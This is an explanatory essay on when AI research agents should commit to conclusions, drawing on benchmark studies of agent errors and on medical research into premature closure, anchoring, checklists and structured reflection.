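# When Should an AI Research Agent Be Allowed to Commit to a Conclusion?

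## What does it mean for a research agent to commit to a conclusion?

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by looking things up. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, searches the web, reads pages, reasons about what they contain and searches again. It then delivers an answer or a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents to the public, and Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes another, in which several agents work on one topic.

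A research agent commits to a conclusion when it treats a claim as settled, either by giving it as the final answer or by relying on it in later work. The agent can commit too early, while the evidence still fits several answers, or too late, after many searches that could no longer change the conclusion.

When an agent commits to a conclusion matters because people act on its reports without rereading the sources, which is work the reports are meant to spare them. Medicine has terms for this danger. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on clinical reasoning, lists "automation complacency", meaning overconfidence in a machine or process, and "diagnostic momentum", in which a patient receives a diagnosis without adequate evidence and one clinic after another passes it on. People can pass on an agent's conclusion in the same way, from report to memo to budget, and the third person to read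 it has little chance of noticing how weak the evidence was.

### A hospital's March figures

Suppose a hospital's recorded infections doubled in March, and its managers ask a research agent why. There are three candidate explanations. There may have been an outbreak, with infection spreading between patients or from a common source. The laboratory may have switched to a more sensitive test that finds infections the old one missed. Or a new reporting rule may require staff to record cases they used to leave out. Any of these could double the count, but only an outbreak would mean that more patients were infected.

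The two more ordinary explanations are realistic. *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreak investigation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists changed reporting procedures and improved diagnostic tests among the reasons why reported cases may rise without an outbreak. In *Impact of molecular testing on reported Clostridoides difficile infection rates*, Ilieş, Benneyan and colleagues (2020) measured how switching to a more sensitive genetic test affected hospitals' recorded rates of one gut infection. The average rate in hospitals that switched rose from 10.9 to 23.9 per 10,000 patient days. After adjustment for other factors, the rise was 75%. Rates shifted an average of 1.6 months after the switch, so a test introduced in late January could produce a jump in March.

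Telling the three apart takes discriminating evidence, which is more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Examples are the date the laboratory changed its test, the number of patients with symptoms, and a similar jump at neighbouring hospitals under the same rule. More than one explanation may contribute to the rise, and the list may omit the real cause. *Identification of a pseudo-outbreak of Clostridium difficile infection* describes a hospital whose recorded rate rose in November 2005 because of a faulty batch of tests, a cause outside the three.

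### Where commitments happen in the loop

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for researchers, finds that research agents increasingly share one design, in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models these agents with three actions: search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch, which returns the text of one page; and stop. One agent in the study took between 42 and 62 steps per question on average, depending on the question set, so it could have stopped at dozens of earlier points.

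The agent begins with a plan. The agent that comes with *DRBench* (2025), a test of research inside companies, can list areas to investigate, the sources it expects to need and its criteria for success. Even a plan can commit the agent to a conclusion. If the hospital's agent turns "why did recorded infections double?" into "find the source of the infection", it has dropped the laboratory and the reporting rule as possible explanations before its first search.

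Then the agent searches and picks which results to open. Each time it skips one, it makes a small bet that the page does not matter. Yu and colleagues use the term "surface-level skimming" for when agents work mostly from the snippets and avoid opening the pages.

After reading, the agent updates its notes. The DRBench agent stores the content and the findings of each round, and a separate component queries that store when it writes the report. Notes are shorter than pages, so they may leave out the doubts a page expresses. A page about "a suspected outbreak" can become a note that reads "outbreak, March", and a later step that uses only the note cannot recover the word "suspected".

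Next the agent decides whether to keep searching. The DRBench agent generates new searches to cover gaps in its research, but it can only cover gaps it recognises. If its plan is to find the "source of the infection", it won't see missing information about the laboratory as a gap. Finally the agent writes its answer, which is the only commitment that everybody can see.

An agent can commit to a conclusion in the middle of a run. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms this takes: the agent accepts a claim, favours a hypothesis, rejects an alternative or drafts a conclusion. The transcript often doesn't state these commitments, so the coding scheme in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) has a label for those a reader can only infer, from an agent acting as if it had settled on an answer that isn't yet fully supported and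 refusing to revise it.

Silently rejecting a candidate answer can do as much harm as silently accepting one. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests agents on tasks such as online shopping, reports 23 runs in which the agent found the best product but then rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a decisive fact. Most often it confused the list price with the price payable. The runs came from 19 test settings, and in 13 of those another attempt handled the same fact correctly and succeeded, so the agents were capable of getting it right.

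An agent can settle on a conclusion early without doing harm. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call early commitment "premature" only when it prevents useful revision. A working hypothesis that the agent would still drop just helps organise the search. They point out that harmful commitment looks the same from outside, because nothing crashes and the run stays coherent around its first reading, whether that reading is right or wrong.

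In the hospital case, the agent's first search might turn up a local news story headlined "Infections double at hospital", which quotes a worried relative who speaks of an outbreak. The agent notes "outbreak in March". It then searches for "hospital outbreak source" and "ward hygiene failures" and finds pages about outbreaks and hygiene, all of which fit. By the sixth page it has a plausible account with six citations, and it writes the report without having asked whether the laboratory had changed its test. The news story, on which the rest of the account depends, was hardly evidence for an outbreak, because a reporter who saw the doubled figure would probably have written the same story under any of the three explanations.

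### Names for the errors

Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine. Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before the evidence is sufficient and then no longer considering alternatives. *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023), from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety body in Massachusetts, defines it for doctors as accepting a diagnosis before it has been fully verified. Anchoring means giving too much weight to what one learned or assumed first. The two overlap in practice, and UCSF's table of biases lists them on a single line. AHRQ, the US federal agency for health-care quality, distinguishes premature closure, which is diagnosis based on preliminary or incomplete information, from anchoring, which is failure to reconsider a provisional diagnosis when conflicting information arrives.

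A suggested wrong answer can anchor a model even when it has all the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received complete evidence, with or without a suggested wrong answer. When the suggestion was worded confidently, one model, Nemotron, missed 102 questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion and correctly answered 18 it had missed, a net fall of 16 percentage points.

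Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that would support the favoured explanation rather than evidence that could refute it. Search satisficing means stopping the search after the first finding. Each of these errors makes the others more likely. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, which observed 25 first-year doctors treating simulated patients, found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. According to the study, confirmation bias also becomes more likely when information arrives piece by piece, as it does on a ward. Research agents get their information that way too. The hospital's agent anchored on the news story, searched only for confirmation and stopped at the first coherent explanation.

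Late commitment is the opposite failure, in which the agent keeps searching or never answers after the evidence has become sufficient. A long search can also follow an early commitment. *DEEPMED* (2026), on a medical research agent, describes an "over-evidence" state in which the agent keeps searching and often just re-verifies the same mistaken hypothesis. Few of those runs ended in a right answer. An agent that keeps re-verifying one hypothesis has already settled on it, so the number of searches can't be used to judge how open the question stayed.

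### When is the evidence sufficient?

An agent commits too early or too late relative to the sufficiency point, which is the earliest moment at which the evidence gathered singles out one answer to the standard required. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a strict version of this point in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. They split 1,050 medical case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and showed them to a model one at a time, along with ten possible diagnoses. After each observation the model could wait or answer. Their sufficiency point, *t\**, is the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis is compatible with everything shown so far. Three language models marked it independently, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

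For any turn, let *s* be 1 if the evidence is sufficient and 0 if it is not, and let *c* be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it waits. The two timing errors are then a premature answer, *c*(1 − *s*), and a delayed one, (1 − *c*)*s*. Their sum is |*s* − *c*|, which is zero only when the model answers with sufficient evidence or waits without it.

| | The agent commits | The agent does not commit |
|---|---|---|
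| **Evidence insufficient** | Premature closure, if it also stops considering alternatives. It reports an outbreak after one news story. | Correct. It keeps searching, or abstains if nothing more is to be had. |
| **Evidence sufficient** | Correct. It names the new test once the laboratory's records have ruled out the rest. | Late commitment. It has those records and goes on reading about hygiene. |

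Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, arrive at nearly the same table for search agents. Their ideal agent answers if and only if the evidence is good, and they call the two departures overconfidence and overcautiousness. But they count evidence as good when it is clear and contains enough information to address the question, even if it doesn't exclude a list of rival explanations. A news story that flatly blamed an outbreak might pass that test. It would fail Feng and colleagues' test, since the laboratory and the reporting rule would both still be possible explanations. However, the stricter test needs a list of rivals and someone who already knows the right answer to mark the point, and an agent in the middle of a run has neither.

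Abaskohi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a commitment as premature only if evidence found later in the same run overturns it. This is practical, but it misses the worst case, in which an agent settles on the outbreak, looks at nothing else, and so never finds the evidence that would overturn its conclusion.

A gate is a check that a conclusion must pass before the agent may accept or release it. The check can happen mid-run or just before the final report. Abaskohi and colleagues built a mid-run gate. Before their agent accepts an intermediate conclusion, a second model estimates how sharply the conclusion would narrow the rival hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would obscure, and how much later work would need redoing if it proved wrong. In their worked example, the agent is writing a report on electricity grids and is about to favour renewables with storage over a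 mix that includes nuclear power as its main conclusion. The favoured hypothesis has a score of 0.62 and its rival 0.38. The recommendation is to search for evidence on reliability in extreme weather before accepting the conclusion.

Sometimes the evidence never becomes sufficient, for example if the hospital kept no record of when its laboratory changed tests. The correct result is then abstention, which means declining to conclude and saying that the evidence does not allow a conclusion. Feng and colleagues count a run that ends without an answer as a failure, which is fair only because their cases always contain enough evidence in the end. Abstention can also be a mistake. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, the model gpt-oss had answered 468 questions correctly from complete evidence. After a turn insisting on a wrong answer, it abstained on 34 of them and adopted the wrong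 answer on 19.

### Right answers on insufficient evidence

The table leaves out whether the answer is true, and so do Feng and colleagues, who score a correct guess before *t\** as a timing error. Suppose the hospital's agent reports an outbreak because of the news story, and there was one. The agent still made a mistake, because it would have written the same report if the laboratory had changed its test. Its conclusion did not depend on whether there was an outbreak, and the managers who read the report cannot tell it from one whose conclusion did.

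Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, turned that argument into an experiment. A language model saw a small table with one decisive entry missing. The instructions said that missing meant unknown, and the model was allowed one lookup, which would have supplied the value. Each table had two hidden versions that looked identical to the model, and its unsupported answer would be right in one and wrong in the other. In 64 cases that needed the lookup, the model gave a definite answer without adequate evidence 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right. The model scored 54 of 64 on accuracy, which counts the eleven correct guesses as successes, but only 43 on whether the evidence supported its answer. The near-even split between right and wrong guesses is due in large part to the paired design, and the tasks are artificial, so the results don't indicate how often deployed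 agents get lucky.

One objection is that, on real questions, an agent that answers from background knowledge is not guessing, and its knowledge may be excellent. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an agent which gene identifies a certain type of cell in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing, but answered PECAM1 anyway as the only option left, and received full marks. Over 18 such questions, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the evidence being removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed, the score fell to 41%.

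Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader asked for. PECAM1 is a fine answer to a general biology question, but it has no support as a finding about that dataset. The hospital's managers also need a finding about specific data, because they want to know what happened in their own building. An agent that had read Ilieş and colleagues might name the new test from general knowledge and be right. But in that study the effect of the switch at individual hospitals ranged from a fall of a quarter to a more than fivefold rise, so the average cannot replace checking this hospital's records.

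Some agents reach right answers through faulty research more often than others. Yu and colleagues had an AI judge check each run for faults of method, such as stopping too early. On one set of search questions, an agent using GPT-5-mini got 41% right, but the judge found only 19% of its runs free of such faults, so more than half of its right answers came from faulty runs. On the same questions, MiroThinker-30B got 73% right, and 72% of its runs were judged free of faults. Comparing accuracy alone would show that MiroThinker-30B did better, but not that its right answers came from sound runs more often.

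Reading the full transcript helps, but it cannot establish whether an agent based its conclusion on the evidence. Zhang and Li prove that for any run, one can construct two agents that take identical steps and give the same answer on the original evidence, yet respond differently when the evidence changes. No score computed from that run alone can distinguish them. To find out whether the hospital's agent based its conclusion on the laboratory's records, someone has to run it again with those records altered and see whether the conclusion changes.

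## How do doctors come to stop too early?

A previously healthy 44-year-old man went to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. His doctors made a wrong diagnosis and kept it for about four months. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013), a commentary for AHRQ, explains how that happened.

The neurological examination was normal, but scans showed masses in two parts of the brain that looked like cancer or infection. Surgeons then took a biopsy, and the pathologist who examined the tissue found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting specialists in three fields, the team made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis of the central nervous system. Newman-Toker considers this a reasonable working diagnosis, since it explained all the recent symptoms. But the pathologist's uncertainty had not adequately reached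 the doctors treating the patient.

They gave him steroids and cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system. His symptoms improved and he went home. The team apparently took the improvement as support for vasculitis and became more confident in the diagnosis. But steroids also relieve symptoms in many other conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them.

The improvement was only weak evidence for vasculitis, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that after the biopsy vasculitis was 70% likely and a tumour 30%, and that steroids make 80% of vasculitis patients and 70% of tumour patients feel better. By Bayes' rule, the improvement raises the probability of vasculitis to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.21), or about 73%. Suppose also that the masses keep growing during treatment in 20% of vasculitis patients and 90% of tumour patients. If a scan then shows growth, the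 probability of vasculitis falls to about 37%.

The man felt well for a month, but repeated scans showed the masses growing. Because he felt well, his doctors slowly reduced the steroids, and the next scan showed further growth. Meanwhile, the clinicians had come to regard the provisional diagnosis as certain, it was recorded that way in the chart, and nobody revisited it. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. He had surgery and chemotherapy and then declined rapidly.

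In this account, doubt about the vasculitis was lost as the diagnosis passed between the pathologist, the hospital team and the clinic, without anyone deciding that it was certain. The word "suspected" can drop out of a research agent's notes in much the same way. Newman-Toker therefore suggests that doctors attach a level of certainty to every diagnosis, on a scale that runs from "speculative" (1–10%) through "possible" (26–50%) and "probable" (76–90%) to "confirmed" (above 99%). The usual warning signs, such as failure to respond to treatment, would not have helped here because this patient seemed to respond.

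Newman-Toker does not fault the doctors for starting treatment before they were sure. Vasculitis carries a significant risk of stroke, so waiting was dangerous too. But doctors who have begun to treat a disease tend to stop asking whether the patient has it. This man needed a rule that let his doctors act before the diagnosis was certain but required them to keep questioning it.

### What the early studies counted

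In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students three case summaries and asked for a complete, precise list of each patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent, and raters agreed well on where it occurred. It also seemed equally common at every level of training, which suggests that experience may not prevent it.

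Twenty years later, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) found that premature closure was the most common cause of the errors it studied. The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors from voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and classified the causes as "no-fault", system-related (such as poor communication or inefficient procedures) or cognitive.

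Seven cases involved only no-fault factors. In the other 93, the researchers found 548 factors, about six per case. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the 100 cases and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 cases must have had both. Premature closure was the most common cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. But with about six factors per case, it is hard to say how many of these errors a rule against premature closure would have prevented.

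Doctors name the same biases when they look back on their own mistakes. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and say which of ten biases had played a part. The physicians blamed anchoring in 60% of cases and premature closure in 58.5%, and they found about three biases per error. However, the most memorable errors are probably not typical, and doctors who have just read the definitions of ten biases are likely to report a few of them.

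In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two assessors looked for errors in recordings of doctors at work rather than relying on the doctors' memories. The recordings covered 70 sessions in which 25 first-year doctors treated a simulated emergency, such as internal bleeding or a drug overdose. Actors playing the staff asked questions like "what are you thinking?" to get the doctors to explain their reasoning. The assessors saw premature closure in 55 sessions and anchoring in 53, and neither became less common as the year went on.

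Yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions. That leaves at most 13 without one, so at least 42 of the 55 sessions with premature closure also produced the right diagnosis. This makes the counts from Graber and from Japan hard to interpret, because neither study had a comparison group of correct diagnoses. Finding early closure in most misdiagnosed cases is weak evidence that it caused the errors if doctors also close early in most of the cases they get right.

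### Does a misleading clue shorten thinking?

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide which cases contain a misleading clue. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared two explanations of how such a clue leads to errors. In the first, the doctor accepts the diagnosis the clue suggests and pays less attention to everything else, so cases with a misleading clue should take less time. In the second, the clue adds a hypothesis that the doctor has to weigh against the others, so these cases should take more time.

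Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions, with a distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or not at all, and each student saw four cases in each version. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer had abdominal pain and signs of liver cirrhosis, and the distracting finding was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error related to the distraction. Software timed the students as they read the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens. Two experts scored each diagnosis as 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

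| Average per case | No distraction | Distraction at the beginning | Distraction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.269 | 0.110 | 0.168 |
| Errors related to the distraction | 0.129 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

A distraction at the beginning cut accuracy by more than half and reading time by 11%. A distraction at the end also reduced accuracy, but the change in reading time was not statistically significant. In both positions the related errors more than doubled. (The paper's text puts the increase at "around 60%", which does not fit its own averages.)

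So when the misleading clue comes first, as the news story did for the hospital's research agent, the result is better evidence for premature closure than for competition between hypotheses. It doesn't explain the errors of students who met the distraction at the end. They had read the rest of the case at close to their normal pace, and they chose the distracting diagnosis almost as often. Every student had to go through every screen before answering, so a gate that only checked whether all the material had been opened would have let all these wrong diagnoses through.

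The experiment has some weaknesses. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible, and were also told that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions encourage premature closure, and Al Essa and colleagues concede that this may have amplified the effect. They also concede that students may have read faster because they were only looking for confirmation of their first idea. Accuracy was just 27% even without any distraction, so many students probably did not have a right answer that a distraction could make them abandon.

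More experienced participants showed the opposite effect on time. *'This time is different'* (Dhaliwal, 2024) discusses an experiment by Mamede and colleagues in which 68 residents spent longer on cases that contained a distraction, but some still fell for it. A misleading clue can evidently cause errors whether people then think less or more, so the time someone spends on a case is a poor measure of whether they have settled on a diagnosis.

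### Would it count as an error if the diagnosis were right?

Newman-Toker, Graber and colleagues, and the Japanese physicians all knew that the reasoning they were judging had led to a wrong diagnosis. Newman-Toker acknowledges that such reviews are open to hindsight bias. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured the size of this effect in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* They asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and mark on a list which biases they saw. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

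The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited the physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members should know the subject better than most doctors.

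Dhaliwal complains that mental shortcuts "attract the name 'bias' when things go wrong". *Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), a response to an earlier comment by Dhaliwal on the Zwaan study, calls the underlying mistake "the hypothesis of special cause". This is the belief that wrong conclusions must come from a different kind of thinking than right ones. The response traces criticism of this belief back more than a century, to the physicist Ernst Mach.

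This objection seriously weakens studies that attach labels after the fact, but it weakens the concept of premature closure less. The physicians in the Zwaan study had deliberately ambiguous cases and a list of biases to choose from. Raters did much better with the narrower task of looking for premature closure in written problem lists, where Voytovich and colleagues reported good agreement. The two assessors of the simulated emergencies, who had trained on a shared questionnaire, agreed well on every error except overconfidence. Hindsight also can't explain the results of Al Essa and colleagues, because students were randomly assigned to different versions of a case and software recorded their reading times.

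The objection still matters to anyone designing a rule to delay conclusions. Someone who reads only a research agent's failed reports will find early commitment in most of them and decide that the agent should have waited. That person also needs to read the successful reports, preferably without knowing which reports failed, to learn how often the agent committed just as early and was right.

### Is the real problem missing knowledge?

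Mamede and colleagues tested whether doctors settle on the wrong diagnosis because they don't know enough to recognise the right one. They first asked the residents to recall the main features of six conditions, then divided them into high-knowledge and low-knowledge groups by how many distinguishing features of each disease they remembered. A week later the residents diagnosed written cases, half of which contained a distraction. In one, a confused patient had a family history of dementia, but the case contained strong evidence of vitamin B12 deficiency.

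The two groups were equally accurate on cases without a distraction. When there was a distraction, the low-knowledge residents were more likely to choose the diagnosis it suggested, although both groups spent the same amount of time on these cases. Dhaliwal concludes that knowledge, not longer deliberation, protected the residents. Al Essa and colleagues also stress missing knowledge. They see premature closure as the result of a doctor becoming confident in an early, wrong hypothesis, rather than as a bias in itself.

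*Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) looked directly for the cause of each error. Its 88 students in Munich worked through eight cases of breathlessness on a computer and got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong. The software recorded which results each student opened, and the students explained their diagnoses in writing. The researchers attributed 24% of the errors to poor diagnostic skills (such as misreading an X-ray), 16% to inadequate knowledge, and only 10% to premature closure.

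Braun and colleagues also show why these causes are hard to separate. In one case the patient had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which students could identify only from an ultrasound scan of the heart. Of the 28 students who got this case wrong, 19 had missed an essential piece of information. A student may skip the scan because they don't know it is needed, don't see its importance for this patient, or have stopped considering any disease it would reveal. Only the last is premature closure, but all three look the same in a medical record. Braun and colleagues suspect that Graber's team, which relied largely on records, may have classified some gaps in knowledge as premature closure.

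Several findings count against the view that doctors stop too early because they lack knowledge. If ignorance caused premature closure, it should become rarer as doctors learn, but Voytovich and colleagues found that it occurred equally often at every level of training. Braun and colleagues argue that it even seems to become more prominent with experience. This is weaker evidence, because premature closure could make up a larger share of experts' errors simply because experts make fewer errors of other kinds. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, also cite studies indicating that experienced clinicians may be biased in how they form and confirm hypotheses. In the simulated emergencies, every participant knew how the conditions typically present, yet the assessors saw premature closure in most sessions.

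Knowledge and the willingness to reconsider probably both matter, though it's unclear from the studies how much each contributes. If a doctor lacks the relevant knowledge, waiting won't help, because it brings no new information. A research agent has an advantage because it can use the delay to look things up, but it may not look up the right things. The Munich students could open any result as often as they liked, and many never opened the one that mattered. The hospital's agent could search for another hour without checking when the laboratory changed its test. A useful rule would have to direct the agent to evidence that distinguishes the look-alikes, which is the kind of knowledge that protected Mamede's residents.

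### When a quick conclusion is right

Dhaliwal also defends quick conclusions. An experienced doctor who sees mottled skin and immediately suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is showing expertise. The same kind of shortcut is a liability when a less informed doctor hears about night sweats and immediately favours tuberculosis. Staal, Alsma and colleagues, who studied diagnosis time and accuracy in 117 residents, likewise caution that slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate.

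Delay can also do harm. In the simulated emergencies, the doctors who reached the right diagnosis took a median of about four minutes, and a patient who is bleeding internally can't wait much longer. Even without an emergency, too little confidence in a correct diagnosis can lead to excessive testing and low-value care, as UCSF warns. If 85 out of 100 early conclusions are right, a rule that delays all of them holds up 85 right answers for a chance to correct 15 wrong ones. The rule is worth having only if it corrects enough of the 15 to outweigh the delay and any right answers that people abandon while they wait.

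This is a good argument against delaying every conclusion by the same amount, but it does not excuse what happened to the man with the brain tumour. A rule that only delayed the first diagnosis would probably still have let his doctors settle on vasculitis, which a biopsy and the advice of three specialties supported. They went wrong later, when repeated scans showed the masses growing and nobody reconsidered the diagnosis. A rule could have helped him only if it applied again after each new scan.

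## Do checklists and forced pauses make doctors more accurate?

Medical schools and hospitals have tried four main remedies for premature closure. Trials of these remedies are the closest human evidence on gates, because most of the trials require a doctor who already has a diagnosis to do something more before settling on it.

A case from *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2023) can illustrate all four. A 48-year-old man became breathless and started coughing while climbing the stairs. He was wheezing, had had two similar attacks in the past month, and had smoked heavily for about 20 years. Suppose his doctor first thinks of asthma.

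| Remedy | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| General warning about bias | Learns in a class, before meeting the patient, how biases cause errors, and tries to notice them when they occur |
| Diagnostic time-out | Stops before acting on the diagnosis of asthma and reconsiders it, perhaps with colleagues |
| Checklist of alternative diagnoses | Reads a prepared list of causes of breathlessness and asks whether another fits better |
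| Structured reflection | Writes down the findings for and against asthma, then does the same for each alternative |

### Warnings and pauses

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) tested the warning on 191 final-year medical students in Canada. A 90-minute seminar taught 145 of them about search satisficing and availability bias (favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind), and they practised countering both biases on sample cases. The other 46 studied privately instead. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed six test cases, each with an X-ray or a heart tracing (ECG).

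Two of the cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger joint in a patient with a broken hand. In these cases, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis. Among those who looked, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the others got it right. In two other cases the correct diagnosis was uncommon, and 45% of each group found it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

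The last two cases had no second diagnosis, yet 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported one. Students reported a second diagnosis at least as often in these cases as in cases that had one. Requiring a research agent to name another possibility might likewise lead it to invent one.

The study by Sherbino and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a benefit of less than about 20 percentage points, and it did not assign students at random. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial that did find a benefit. In that trial, mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases of childhood bipolar disorder. But *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman and colleagues, 2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise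 their knowledge has small, consistent benefits. This conclusion carries extra weight because Sherbino, who is sceptical that slower thinking helps, co-wrote the paper with Mamede and Schmidt, who developed a form of structured reflection.

Telling doctors to slow down has done little better. In a randomised trial, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), volunteer medical professionals solved written cases designed to induce bias. Some used the "SLOW" mnemonic, which prompted them to stop and think. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnosis, the prompt made no difference to accuracy. An earlier review, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017), describes two experiments in which residents were told either to be quick or to take their time and consider all the data. Those told to take their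 time spent about 20 seconds longer on each case and were no more accurate.

Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, let doctors decide for themselves when to look again. After diagnosing 16 cases, 47 residents could revise any of their answers. They reconsidered only 8% of their diagnoses, although their average score was just 1.20 out of 2. The average score on the diagnoses they revised rose from 0.64 to 0.90, but there were so few of these that the overall average rose only to 1.22.

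The residents chose well which answers to revise, since those answers were initially much worse than average. But they didn't revise most of their mistakes. An optional check will miss many of the errors doctors don't suspect, and a research agent that decides for itself when to double-check may have the same problem.

### Supplying the alternatives

In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed three types of checklist: one about how to think, one of diagnoses to consider and one of common pitfalls. In a study that Mamede and Schmidt review, Shimizu and colleagues compared a checklist about thinking with a checklist of diagnoses. The checklist about thinking, which included questions such as whether any bias had affected the user's reasoning, did not improve medical students' diagnoses. The checklist of diagnoses improved them on complex cases.

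Experienced doctors also did better with specific guidance. Sibbald and colleagues had expert physicians recheck their ECG readings. Rechecking alone made no difference, but rechecking with a list of key features, such as abnormal intervals between parts of the heartbeat, made the readings more accurate.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer et al., 2021) suggests a possible reason for this. The diagnoses doctors consider determine what information they look for and how they interpret it, so they may miss a disease they haven't thought of even when they see evidence for it. Similarly, a list that included a change of laboratory test would give the hospital's research agent something new to look up.

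There is less evidence that lists help with real patients. In *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors*, Ely and Graber (2015) randomly assigned 14 doctors in an emergency department and a same-day clinic to use a checklist or work as usual. After taking the history and examining the patient, doctors in the checklist group read aloud a list of possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint. Across 100 patients, the checklist did not significantly reduce errors.

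This pilot trial included so few doctors that it could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. It still matters because trials like it are rare. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that studies of how doctors think have mostly relied on experiments or simulations.

### Listing findings for and against

Structured reflection asks the most of the doctor. In the version that Mamede and Schmidt call deliberate reflection, the doctor goes through these steps:

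1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were correct, but are not.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat the analysis, as often as needed.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

A fourth-year student did this for the breathless man. The student listed wheezing and attacks after exercise as evidence for asthma, and his age when the attacks began and his lack of any allergy history as evidence against it. The student also noted that asthma should make a patient take longer than normal to breathe out, which the case did not mention. After analysing chronic lung disease and a blood clot in the lung, the student still ranked asthma first.

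A doctor who is only looking for confirmation could fill in the list of supporting findings and stop there. To list the missing findings, the doctor has to work out which findings the diagnosis predicts and check whether the patient has them.

In one experiment, deliberate reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35% compared with quick diagnosis, but made no difference on simple cases. In another, residents who read a Wikipedia page about Legionnaires' disease or Q fever were more likely to misdiagnose similar-looking diseases later that day. When they then reflected on the cases, their accuracy returned to the level of residents who had not been misled. This is encouraging for cases like the hospital agent's, where the agent went wrong because of a news story it had read first.

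Most of the favourable evidence comes from Mamede and Schmidt's own research programme, as they acknowledge, and other groups have had less success. Ilgen and colleagues asked almost 400 clinicians to list the three most likely diagnoses for each case, then the features that supported each diagnosis and those it did not explain. They found no benefit. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) compared first impressions with short and long forms of guided reflection in 186 students, and neither form improved accuracy.

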